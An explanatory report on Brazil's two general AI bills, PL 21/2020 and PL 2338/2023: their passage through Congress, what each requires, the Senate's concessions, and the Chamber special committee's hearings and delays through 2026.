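# Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and the AI bills PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

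## What was PL 21/2020, and why did it never become law?

Brazil's Congress has worked on two general bills on artificial intelligence (AI), but neither had become law by 1 October 2026. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed the first, PL 21/2020, in September 2021. (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill, and is followed by the bill's number and year.) The Senate shelved that bill in December 2024 and approved its own, PL 2338/2023, which was still before the Chamber on 1 October 2026. PL 21/2020 was a short bill of ten articles, mostly principles and guidance for public bodies, with no penalties.

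### How a bill passes through Congress

An ordinary bill needs the approval of both houses before it goes to the president, who may sign or veto it. In each house a legislator, the rapporteur (*relator*), studies the bill, writes a report on it and proposes the text for the vote. Rapporteurs often rewrite a bill completely, producing a substitute text (*substitutivo*). Committees normally finish their work before the full house votes, but under the urgency procedure (*regime de urgência*) the full house can vote without waiting for them.

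Under Article 65 of the 1988 Constitution, the house that passes a bill first is the initiating house, and the other is the reviewing house. If the reviewing house approves the bill unchanged, the text goes to the president, and if it rejects the bill, the bill fails. If it amends the bill, the text returns to the initiating house, which makes the final decision to accept or reject the changes but cannot add new ones.

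PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so the deputies would have had the final decision on any changes the Senate made. The senators have that power over PL 2338/2023, which began in the Senate, and can restore their own wording if the deputies rewrite it. Senator Marcos Rogério, then leader of the opposition, told reporters in December 2024 that the text would return to the Senate if the Chamber altered it, Brasil de Fato reported.

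### The bill in the Chamber, 2020–2021

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from the state of Ceará for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), introduced PL 21/2020 on 4 February 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. From 12 February the bill was with the Chamber's committee on science and technology, according to Krost's *Projeto de Lei no 21/2020 e a Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. The Chamber placed it under urgency in July 2021. Digital Policy Alert records an "approval" on 6 July, which probably refers to that step, since the deputies did not vote on the text itself until 29 September.

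The rapporteur was Luisa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná who then belonged to the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB). According to the Chamber's summary of the sitting, *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2021), the deputies first dealt with a motion to take the bill off the agenda, and Canziani then delivered her report. Leo de Brito, speaking for the Workers' Party (PT), sought to postpone the debate by one session because he thought the text needed adjusting, but his party later dropped its delaying motions and supported the bill.

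The deputies approved Canziani's substitute by 413 votes to 15, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021). Only the left-wing party PSOL opposed it. Speaking for the party, Talíria Petrone objected that the Chamber had held too little discussion and too few public hearings, the news site Congresso em Foco reported. The Chamber then rejected two PT amendments. One would have required a prior impact study, with a public report, for high-risk AI projects. Congresso em Foco describes the other as a mechanism for users to take part in preventing discrimination, while TozziniFreire describes it as a duty on public bodies to promote diversity.

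### What the deputies approved

The Federal Senate's *Bill of Law No. 21, of 2020* (2020) gives the approved text in English. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works by a computational process from goals set by humans. The system must be able to learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, and it makes predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The article then lists techniques, including machine learning, systems that use knowledge or logic, and statistical methods. The law would not have applied to automation that only follows preset parameters and lacks this ability to learn. This exclusion conflicts with the list, because a diagnostic program that runs on rules written by doctors is a standard example of a knowledge-based system, but the law would not have covered it if it did not learn.

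Articles 3 to 5 set out objectives, foundations and principles. Most are very broad, such as seeking results that benefit humanity, but the transparency principle is fairly concrete. It would have given people a right to know when they were dealing with a chatbot or other AI system, and who operated it. If a system posed a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they could also have learned the general criteria it worked by, subject to trade secrecy.

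Another principle would have let developers train AI systems on protected works without infringing copyright, as long as this did not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Projeto de Lei sobre o desenvolvimento e aplicação de Inteligência Artificial* noted that Brazil's copyright law contained no such exception.

Article 6 addresses the state rather than companies. Public bodies were to make specific rules for AI "only when absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. They would first have had to consult the public and carry out a regulatory impact analysis. They would also have had to weigh a system's concrete risks against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems that do not use AI.

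The bill would have left AI oversight to existing authorities in each sector instead of creating an AI regulator. A financial regulator, for instance, would have overseen credit scoring, and a health regulator would have overseen diagnostic software. Under article 8, these authorities were to monitor how risks were managed in practice, establish "rights, duties, and responsibilities" and recognise self-regulatory institutions. Companies could adopt codes of conduct, and article 4 allowed these to count as an indication of compliance. Article 9 reserved AI legislation to the federal level, which would have ruled out state and municipal AI laws.

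Article 6 also covered future rules on civil liability for harm caused by AI systems. Unless a law provided otherwise, liability was to be based on fault, so the injured person would have to show that the developer or operator acted negligently or with intent. The rules were also to consider each party's actual part in the events and its reasonable efforts to meet international standards and good market practice.

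The same article makes an exception for consumers. A supplier would have had to compensate a consumer without proof of fault, but only for its own share of the damage. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, would have been liable for harm their agents caused to others, and could then have recovered the money from an agent who acted with intent or fault. A bank customer harmed by an automated credit decision could have claimed as a consumer, without proving fault, while a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's screening software would probably have had to prove it.

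None of the ten articles sets a fine, suspension or other sanction for ignoring the principles. Apart from claims for damages, companies would have faced pressure only from other statutes, such as the Consumer Protection Code, and from any rules the sector authorities chose to make.

### What Canziani changed

Bismarck's original bill had sixteen articles and, according to its opening provision, established "principles, rights, duties and governance instruments" for the use of AI. The fullest account of it is *Nota Técnica sobre o Projeto de Lei 21/2020*, which Salomão, Leme and colleagues wrote in their own names while working with a centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. The original's articles 7 and 8 covered the rights of interested persons and the defence of those rights, and article 9 listed duties for those who develop or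 operate AI.

Canziani's substitute has no separate articles on either subject. It keeps the right to information as part of the transparency principle. Its closest equivalent to a list of duties is a principle of "responsible innovation", under which companies document their internal management and take responsibility for results within the limits of their participation.

The original bill also provided for AI impact reports, which were to describe a system's life cycle and the measures for managing risk at each phase. Federal, state and municipal authorities could have asked companies to publish them. Data Privacy Brasil, a data protection school and non-profit research association, welcomed the idea in its comments on the bill but wanted the law to specify a minimum content and procedure. Canziani removed the reports. Her text allows an authority that finds a high risk in a specific case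 to request information about safety measures, subject to trade secrecy, but does not provide for publication. The PT's first amendment would have restored an impact study for high-risk systems, and its defeat confirmed that the omission was deliberate.

The list of aims also changed. Bismarck had included respect for labour rights among the foundations and the reduction of social and regional inequalities among the objectives, but neither phrase remains in the approved text. Canziani added the encouragement of self-regulation, the freedom of business models, Brazil's place in global value chains and environmental protection.

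### The objections, and how they hold up

Data Privacy Brasil and Salomão et al. were commenting on Bismarck's original bill, so some of what they wrote does not apply to the version the Chamber passed. But their main complaint fits that version better than the original.

Data Privacy Brasil argued that the bill had too many principles and too few binding rules, and so lacked the coercive force that distinguishes a statute from ethical guidelines. It asked for a mixture of the two, accepting that strict command-and-control regulation had also proved insufficient. Salomão and colleagues, by contrast, considered the original bill binding, largely because article 9 imposed duties, but faulted it for having no penalties. They compared it with the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI regulation, which provided for fines of up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

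Canziani's substitute dropped the article on duties, which had been the best reason for calling the bill binding. Article 8 left the duties to sector authorities, who know their fields better than legislators do. But it set no deadline, and article 6 allowed them to make specific rules only when absolutely necessary, so an authority could have complied with the law by doing nothing.

Data Privacy Brasil also thought the original leaned too far towards economic aims, and proposed adding principles of precaution and prevention. Precaution means that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious or irreversible harm. The approved text includes prevention, but requires only measures that are reasonable, available and economically feasible. It omits precaution, and its rule that regulation must be proportionate to concrete risks and their probability would have made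 it hard for an authority to act on a danger that nobody could yet measure.

It is less clear that the Chamber rushed the bill. Salomão and colleagues argued that urgency was incompatible with the public debate the subject needed, and noted that the European proposal had followed a consultation with 1,215 contributions. They asked for further hearings, new consultations and a working group. The bill spent almost twenty months in the Chamber, and the science and technology committee heard outside experts, including Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil. In the last stage, however, Canziani presented her report to the full house and won the vote on it in a single sitting.

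The FGV note did not simply oppose the bill. It called the decision to take up the subject sound, and after the vote Bismarck publicly thanked Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who co-wrote the note.

Salomão and colleagues recommended a liability model based on an analysis of risk, with flexible levels of control. After the vote, Brazilian legal scholars argued intensely over the bill's fault-based guideline, because thinking about civil liability had been moving towards compensation without proof of fault for risky activities. The approved text applied a stricter rule only where the victim was a consumer or a public service caused the harm, regardless of how risky the system was. A trivial shopping app would therefore have fallen under the stricter rule, while dangerous industrial software that involved no consumer would have fallen under the fault-based one. Salomão and colleagues also observed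 that some models are too opaque to explain completely, and a victim who cannot find out why a system failed will struggle to show that somebody was negligent. The guideline did yield to any law that provided otherwise, so Congress could still have adopted a stricter rule later.

According to Congresso em Foco, Canziani defended her text on the floor by saying she had taken the best of international experience, with risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. She also argued that failure to approve the bill that day would inhibit investment. The list of techniques in article 2 closely follows an annex to the European Commission's proposal. But the Commission also proposed specific obligations and fines, while Canziani's text used risk only as a guide to how far authorities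 should intervene.

A better argument for a light law is that detailed rules written in 2021 could have become outdated quickly. The bill reflects this concern. Article 4 recognises that AI is "dynamic", and article 6 favours flexible regulatory techniques where risks are low. Data Privacy Brasil accepted part of this reasoning, writing that principles can guide developers and regulators until institutions have the experience to define more specific duties. But this argument does not explain why the bill had no penalties, since a short law can state a few stable duties, attach sanctions to them and leave the technical detail to regulators.

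### The end in the Senate

The Chamber sent the bill to the Senate on 30 September 2021, under Article 65, and the Senate formally read it on 3 February 2022. That year the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to draft a substitute for three bills, PL 21/2020 and two by senators, according to the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*. If the senators had approved such a substitute as an amendment to PL 21/2020, the text would have gone back to the Chamber for a final decision.

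The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, used much of the jurists' draft in a new bill, PL 2338/2023, which became the focus of debate, according to Gomes (2024), in *Parecer*. Senator Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur of the temporary committee that considered the Senate's AI bills together. He recommended approving a rewritten version of PL 2338/2023 and declaring PL 21/2020 superseded (*prejudicada*), meaning that the Senate would shelve it because another decision had made a vote on it pointless. The committee adopted his report on 5 December 2024.

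Five days later the full Senate approved the rewritten PL 2338/2023, and PL 21/2020 was archived with six other bills, as the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) shows. Digital Policy Alert lists the outcome as "rejected", which is slightly misleading, because the senators passed a different bill on the same subject and never voted the Chamber's text down. The deputies, who had passed the first AI bill, now had to review the Senate's.

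## What does the Senate's bill, PL 2338/2023, require?

PL 2338/2023 regulates AI according to the risk of each use. It bans some uses and imposes duties on a longer list of high-risk uses. People affected by a high-risk system gain the right to an explanation and a human review. Unlike PL 21/2020, the bill sets fines of up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue per infringement.

### How the Senate arrived at its text

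Pacheco took much of PL 2338/2023 from the draft by the commission of jurists. On his initiative, the Senate set up its temporary AI committee on 15 August 2023, according to an early report by Gomes. Gomes presented his first rewrite of the bill in June 2024 and revised it in July, November and December, while senators proposed 198 amendments. The opening article of Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) aimed to protect fundamental rights and secure safe, reliable systems. Gomes added responsible innovation and competitiveness.

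The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 in a symbolic vote, which has no formal count, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), names four senators who opposed it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate adjusted the wording of article 44 and rejected every floor amendment that had not been withdrawn. It sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

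Some summaries do not match the approved text. For instance, Brasil de Fato's report on the vote listed subliminal techniques among the bans, but the ban on manipulation does not mention them. The full substitute is in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, a supplementary opinion of 3 December 2024. Two days later he read out several more changes, which appear in the committee's transcript, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The article numbers below come from the 3 December text. Some may differ in the version the Chamber received, because Gomes then deleted one article and inserted another.

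### Scope and prohibited uses

Article 4 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bill exempts private, non-economic use by individuals, systems developed and used solely for national defence, and services that only store or transport data. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but other laws still apply to that work, and tests in real conditions must follow the bill.

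Article 13 bans AI meant to steer people's behaviour in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights, including by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It also bans systems intended to help produce or spread child sexual abuse material. Public bodies may not use a universal score of people's social behaviour or personality to control access to services if the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate. The bill also bans autonomous weapons, but this ban probably would not bind the armed forces because the bill exempts national defence.

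Another ban covers systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate whether they will commit a crime. Yet article 14 lists administrative authorities' profiling of individuals to predict offences as high-risk rather than banned. The two provisions overlap, and neither settles which would prevail.

Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition, is also illegal, with four exceptions:

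- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation and where no other means of proof is available
- searches for victims or missing people, and serious, imminent threats to life or physical safety
- suspects caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison
- the recapture of fugitives and the enforcement of arrest warrants and court-ordered restrictions

The exception for warrants is broad, since cameras can identify a wanted person only by scanning everyone who passes. But the bill requires such use to be strictly necessary and requires a public official to review the system's match.

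### The high-risk list and who may change it

Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses:

- safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks
- student admissions, decisive academic assessments and student monitoring
- recruitment, screening, promotion, dismissal and the evaluation of workers
- access to essential public and private services, including welfare benefits
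- the prioritising of calls to essential services such as firefighters and medical assistance
- help for judicial authorities in investigating facts and applying the law
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces
- support for medical diagnosis and procedures
- police searches of large datasets for behavioural patterns and profiles
- the weighing of evidence and prediction of offences by administrative authorities
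- emotion recognition from biometric data
- immigration and border control

Some entries on the list apply only above a certain level of risk. Diagnostic software, for instance, counts only if it poses a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. A system also falls outside the class if it does not influence the decision or performs only a narrow procedural task. The list does not name credit scoring, so its status would depend on whether regulators treat credit as an essential service.

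Sector authorities, such as health or financial regulators, would specify which systems fall within the twelve uses. They could also add new uses to the list, within a national system (SIA) coordinated by the data protection authority (ANPD). A new use must meet at least one of ten criteria, such as a significant effect on a vulnerable group or a lack of transparency that makes the system hard to supervise. Before any change, the authorities must consult the public, hear the affected industries and analyse the regulatory impact. Gomes argued that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses legislators had failed to foresee.

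Article 12 does not require a company to carry out a preliminary assessment of its system's risk class, but doing so can count in its favour when the authorities set a penalty. A sector authority can demand an assessment, and the ANPD can reclassify a system after hearing the company. A company that skips the assessment must still meet all the duties if its use is on the list, but regulators may find it harder to learn that the system exists.

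### The rights of people affected

Article 5 gives everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, the right to privacy, to the correction of unlawful bias, and to know that they are interacting with AI. Companies must give this information free of charge, using standard icons.

For high-risk systems, article 6 adds the right to an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it, and the right to human review of decisions. The explanation must be free, in plain language and provided within a reasonable time, although companies can withhold trade secrets. The right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art, so a company may be able to argue that full review is impracticable. People can enforce their rights before the authorities or in court, individually or collectively.

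Article 8 requires human supervision while a high-risk system operates. A company can use other effective measures instead if it proves that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

### Duties of developers and deployers

The bill distinguishes developers, who build a system, from distributors and deployers (*aplicadores*), who use it in their own name or for their own benefit. Under article 18, the deployer of a high-risk system must document its operation, its tests and the degree of human supervision. It must also check the results for accuracy and unlawful discrimination, and act to reduce bias. The developer must test the system for safety, keep records and give deployers the information they need. Both need only make "reasonable efforts" to meet these duties, and sector authorities can relax them. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its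 purpose counts as its developer.

Articles 25 to 28 also require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. It covers the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures taken to reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The company must complete it before the system enters the market and update it throughout the system's life. Its conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets.

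The developer or deployer that places the system on the market must carry out the assessment. A company that buys a finished product and uses it only internally could therefore argue that the assessment is the seller's job. Public bodies face stricter rules and must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment identifies.

Article 42 requires companies to report serious incidents, including threats to life and grave violations of fundamental rights, to the sector authority. The duty starts only once the authority has set a deadline and defined what counts as serious.

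### General-purpose and generative models

A risk class based on use is hard to apply to a model that can do many things. Article 29 therefore makes the preliminary assessment compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems. The assessment must consider the uses that the developer can reasonably expect and whether there is systemic risk, meaning potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights. This definition has no numerical threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so its reach would depend heavily on later regulation.

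Before commercially releasing a system with systemic risk, the developer must document its tests and any risks it could not remove, use only lawfully collected data, and publish a summary of the training data. It must also design the system to reduce energy use and write instructions that other companies can understand. These duties still apply if the system is open source, but the ANPD can simplify or waive them.

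Developers that let other companies build on their models must work with those companies to reduce risks. Systems that generate synthetic content must attach an identifier that shows the content's origin or authenticity. Separate articles cover copyright.

### Liability and fines

The bill creates no new liability regime. Consumers harmed by an AI system would rely on the Consumer Protection Code, and other victims on the Civil Code and special legislation. Judges would decide which liability rules apply by considering the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the law already has a regime for the kind of organisation involved.

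Article 37 also requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous. An opaque model would then make the case harder for the company as well as for the victim.

Under article 50, the authorities can issue a warning, impose a fine, publicise the infringement, suspend the system or forbid the company to process certain databases. They can also bar the company from regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules, for up to five years. For prohibited systems, they must at least impose a fine and, if the offender is a company, partially or totally suspend its activities. Public bodies are exempt from fines but not from the other sanctions.

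The ceiling on fines is badly drafted. The article limits a fine to R$50 million in total per infringement, then adds, for private companies, "or" up to 2% of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. It is unclear whether the R$50 million is an absolute cap or one of two alternative ceilings.

### What the Senate softened before the vote

The largest concession was to stop classing the AI systems of internet applications as high-risk, a category that would have covered social networks' recommendation systems. Gomes removed them from the draft's high-risk list on 3 December at the request of Marcos Rogério and other senators, saying the entry was too generic and could affect freedom of expression.

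At that point he refused to drop a related criterion, which let regulators classify new uses as high-risk if they endangered information integrity, free expression or democracy. He pointed out that the United Nations and the G20 had endorsed the idea of information integrity. Two days later he deleted that criterion too, citing freedom of expression.

On 5 December Gomes also removed article 31, which had required developers of any commercial generative system to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. He again cited free expression, but the article had also covered other fundamental rights and the environment. Without article 31, the detailed safety duties for generative models apply only where there is systemic risk or a high-risk use.

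He then accepted an amendment by Rogério (2024) as article 77. It allows only specific legislation to regulate online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Regulators therefore probably could not put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list themselves.

Business won other changes as well. Gomes made the preliminary assessment optional instead of compulsory, and the civil society network Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) has since asked for it to be compulsory again. He also cut impact-assessment requirements that he considered excessive. On 3 December Brasil de Fato still listed the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta among the bill's opponents, but on 5 December Gomes told the committee that the CNI had indicated its agreement with the text.

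Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the November draft but regretted setbacks for workers' rights. Gomes later rejected two amendments that would have guaranteed human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties. Their rejection matters less than it seems, because the bill's high-risk list includes dismissal and the evaluation of workers' behaviour, and the general right to human review applies to uses on that list.

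### A CV-screening tool under both bills

Suppose a retailer with annual gross revenue of R$1 billion in Brazil, after taxes on sales, buys a CV-screening tool from a software company. The tool ranks applicants, and recruiters read only the top fifth of the CVs. It learned from past hiring to mark down career breaks, so it rejects a woman who spent three years caring for a child.

Under PL 21/2020, the retailer would have had only general principles to follow and would have faced no fine. The applicant could have learned that an AI system was involved and perhaps what general criteria it used, but the bill itself gave her no right to contest the ranking or have a person read her CV. To get compensation, she would probably have had to prove fault.

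Under PL 2338/2023, the tool is high-risk because it screens job candidates. The exception for narrow procedural tasks would not help, since the ranking determines whose CV a recruiter reads. As deployer, the retailer would have to:

- tell applicants that an AI system screens their CVs, and how to exercise their rights
- document how the tool works in practice, its tests and the degree of human supervision
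- check the rankings for unlawful discrimination and reduce any bias it finds

The software company would have to fulfill the developer's duties and carry out the impact assessment. The retailer's part in that assessment is less clear, but the ANPD could order an assessment. The retailer would also become a developer if it substantially modified the tool.

The rejected applicant could demand an explanation of her ranking, contest it and ask for a person to review the decision. These rights would not entitle her to the job. If the retailer refused, she could complain to the authorities or sue. If she sued for damages and the tool's workings were too hard for her to investigate, she could ask the judge to make the retailer disprove her case.

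Two percent of the retailer's revenue is R$20 million. That is the maximum fine for one infringement if R$50 million is an absolute cap, but if the two ceilings are alternatives, the maximum is R$50 million. For a retailer with revenue of R$5 billion, the maximum would be R$50 million on the first reading and R$100 million on the second. The authorities would set the actual fine based on factors such as the gravity of the breach, the company's good faith and how quickly it corrected the problem. They could also suspend the tool, and the retailer would still have to compensate the applicant in full for any damage it caused her.

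## Who leads the Chamber's special committee, and how far has it got?

Luisa Canziani chairs the special committee on PL 2338/2023, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur, writes its report. The committee finished its public hearings on 30 September 2025 and planned to vote by the end of that year. Ribeiro had not finished the report in June 2026, and there appears to have been no report or vote by early December. The committee will end with the legislature on 31 January 2027, but the bill will survive.

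### The committee and its officers

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, created the committee on 4 April 2025 under article 34 of the Chamber's rules, which allows a special committee when a bill concerns more than three standing committees. The committee has 34 full seats and as many alternates, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Party leaders nominate the members and the Chamber's president appoints them.

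Motta's list of 29 April filled 30 of the committee's full seats, and no party came close to a majority. Former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party had six members, and the federation led by the Workers' Party (PT) had five. The seat for PSOL and its ally Rede was vacant. PSOL had been the only party to oppose PL 21/2020 in 2021.

The official transcript of a hearing on 10 September 2025, Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), confirms three of the officers:

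- **Chair:** Luisa Canziani, of the PSD in Paraná, who wrote the Chamber's version of PL 21/2020
- **Second vice-chair:** Reginaldo Lopes, of the PT in Minas Gerais
- **Rapporteur:** Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the PP in Paraíba, which is also Motta's home state

The other two vice-chairs are reportedly Adriana Ventura of São Paulo, from the free-market party Novo, and Gustavo Gayer of Goiás, from the Liberal Party. Gayer was a full member on Motta's list, but Ventura was an alternate. Marcel van Hattem held Novo's one full seat, so the party would probably have had to give it to Ventura before she could become a vice-chair.

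There is no sign that the chair or rapporteur has since changed. Canziani was still chair in October 2025, and PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as rapporteur on 25 August 2026, during the election campaign.

### What each office controls

The chair calls and runs the meetings, decides what the committee votes on and when, and formally appoints the rapporteur. The vice-chairs stand in for her. Lopes, for example, opened the hearing of 10 September and handed over to Canziani when she arrived.

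As rapporteur, Ribeiro has the most influence over the content, although the members can still change his text or vote it down.

Motta draws up the full house's voting agenda after consulting the party leaders, so he can delay the vote on a finished report even though he does not run the committee. He can also help a bill bypass a slow committee. If at least 257 of the 513 deputies approve urgency, the rapporteur can deliver his report directly to the full house, as Canziani did with PL 21/2020.

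### The work plan and the hearings

The committee first met on 20 May 2025 to elect its officers. A week later it adopted a four-phase work plan, set out in the Comissão Especial's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). It planned to hold ten hearings from June to September, followed by five regional seminars and an international one. Ribeiro was to complete his report by 25 November, and the committee was to debate and vote on it in November and December.

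The hearings took three weeks longer than planned, and the time for each subject changed:

| Subject | Planned dates (2025) | Actual dates (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of AI and models of regulation | 10 June | 10 and 17 June |
| Fundamental rights and new technologies | 17 June, 8 July | 8 July |
| Governance of AI | 15 July | 6 August |
| National ecosystem and competitiveness | 5 August | 12 August |
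| Infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes | 12 and 19 August | 19 and 26 August |
| Generative AI and copyright | 26 August, 2 September | 2, 9 and 10 September |
| AI in public services and critical infrastructure | 9 September | 16 and 30 September |

Copyright and public services each got one more session, while fundamental rights went from two sessions to one. Rights also came up under other headings, so the reduction was smaller than it looks in the table.

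Deputies proposed the hearings through formal requests. The session of 10 September combined eight requests from six deputies of different parties, and covered information integrity as well as copyright. Each guest could speak for up to ten minutes, and each deputy had three minutes for questions.

The committee held twelve hearings with outside speakers. The Chamber's own numbering is higher because it counts every meeting, including those to elect officers and adopt the work plan. The first hearing was therefore the third meeting, and the tenth hearing, on 10 September, was the twelfth meeting.

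Data Privacy Brasil's study *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) also counts twelve hearings, but it treats the work-plan meeting of 27 May as the first and leaves out the hearing on 10 September. Its figures on speakers cover only eleven hearings.

### Who spoke at the hearings

Rodrigues and colleagues followed the hearings as they took place, summarised the speeches and checked their notes against the Chamber's records. They sorted the speakers into four groups by the organisation they represented. The private sector had the largest share (33.1%), followed by government (27.7%), civil society (21.6%), and academics and technical experts (15%).

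These figures are averages of the percentages for each hearing, so a session with five speakers counts as much as one with eight. They add up to only 97.4%, apparently because the last figure, for academics and technical experts, is wrong. It comes to about 17.6% when calculated from the study's own tables. The private sector's share is nearly the same if every speaker counts equally, since it supplied 24 of the 71 speakers named in the tables, or about a third.

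The classification matters more. The study defines associations made up only of companies as private, but it places the speakers for the telecoms industry association Conexis Brasil, record companies and book publishers under civil society. Moving these three speakers to the private sector would raise its share to 38% of those named. Including the missing hearing would lower that share slightly, because its seven guests included representatives of the National Federation of Journalists and Reporters Without Borders.

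The mix of speakers also varied greatly by subject. The work plan called for speakers from civil society, government, academia and business at the session on competitiveness, but only government and business representatives spoke there. Four of the seven speakers on governance came from government, including the heads or representatives of the ANPD, the central bank and the telecoms regulator Anatel. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and IBM each sent a speaker to one of the hearings.

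A count of speakers does not show whose arguments persuaded Ribeiro. Data Privacy Brasil was also a participant, since its director, Bruno Bioni, spoke at the first hearing. The authors describe the study as analysis rather than the organisation's position, but they conclude by calling for a Brazilian model based on the rights in the 1988 Constitution.

### What they discussed

The study identifies six dominant topics: the balance between innovation and regulation, computing infrastructure, fundamental rights, copyright, digital sovereignty and governance. It does not count how often each came up, so the selection is based on the authors' reading of the speeches.

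Many speakers saw data centres as a way to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign technology, while others thought the environmental damage was too great. On sovereignty, some wanted national clouds and data centres, and others warned that strict requirements could isolate Brazil from international innovation.

Speakers debated the Senate's plan to govern AI through a national system (SIA) coordinated by the ANPD. Some wanted a new AI regulator because they feared that existing bodies would be overloaded and their powers would overlap. Others thought it cheaper and legally safer to rely on the ANPD and Anatel. One of the most heated arguments was about copyright, and whether developers should pay for the works they use in training or only for commercial use of the results.

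Rodrigues and colleagues also looked for ideas that the Senate had hardly discussed, checking them against the Senate's final report. They highlight three:

- shared public computing facilities for start-ups and small companies
- a role for the states, following the example of Piauí, which presented its own AI model
- digital bioethics committees for AI in health care

The study's longer list of new themes includes separate rules for foundation models and for the products built on them, though the Senate's text already has special duties for general-purpose models.

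### Why the report is late

The regional seminars began on 10 October 2025. Canziani said at the first seminar that the series would explore successful uses of AI in Brazil, so it was unlikely to resolve disputes over the bill's wording. Data Privacy Brasil still expected the committee's final report in December, but the report did not appear.

A vote seemed close in June 2026. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main items for Congress that week. Two days later, Motta ruled out a vote that week, saying that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the voting agenda, and the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also presented agreement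 with the Senate as a condition for the vote.

The blocked agenda was probably the least serious obstacle. Under the Constitution, urgent government bills and provisional measures can hold up other votes after 45 days, but only until the house deals with them. The talks with the Senate matter more, because senators will have the final say and could undo months of the Chamber's work.

On 17 June, Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro wanted Congress to give priority to a separate bill on incentives for data centres and had ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill.

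By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), an article on the business news site Startupi. In the meantime, companies still had to comply with the Superior Electoral Court's AI rules for the 2026 campaign.

The latest official status is from 1 October 2026, when Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described PL 2338/2023 as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached. Ribeiro's report must also cover these bills, and he can take ideas from them or recommend rejecting them. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still placed the bill in the Chamber on 5 November.

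### What the Chamber approved in the meantime

While the general bill waited, the Chamber's standing Committee on Science, Technology and Innovation approved two narrower bills. In June 2026 it backed one on consumers' rights, the telecoms news site TeleSíntese reported in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). According to Mann's *Brazil Advances AI Consumer Protection Rules With Real Teeth* (2026), companies would have to disclose their use of AI to consumers, let them request human review of automated decisions, and audit for discrimination. Consumers could also have their data deleted.

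This overlaps with PL 2338/2023, which limits human review to high-risk systems. If Congress passed both bills without coordinating them, a customer might have two different rights to have the same decision reviewed.

In August the same committee approved a substitute text for Deputy Amom Mandel's bill, PL 6706/25. The text would amend the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic internet law, so that the rules on protecting and processing data also cover data used by AI systems, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Since a standing committee voted on these two bills, they were probably not among those attached to PL 2338/2023. The committee votes alone did not make either bill law.

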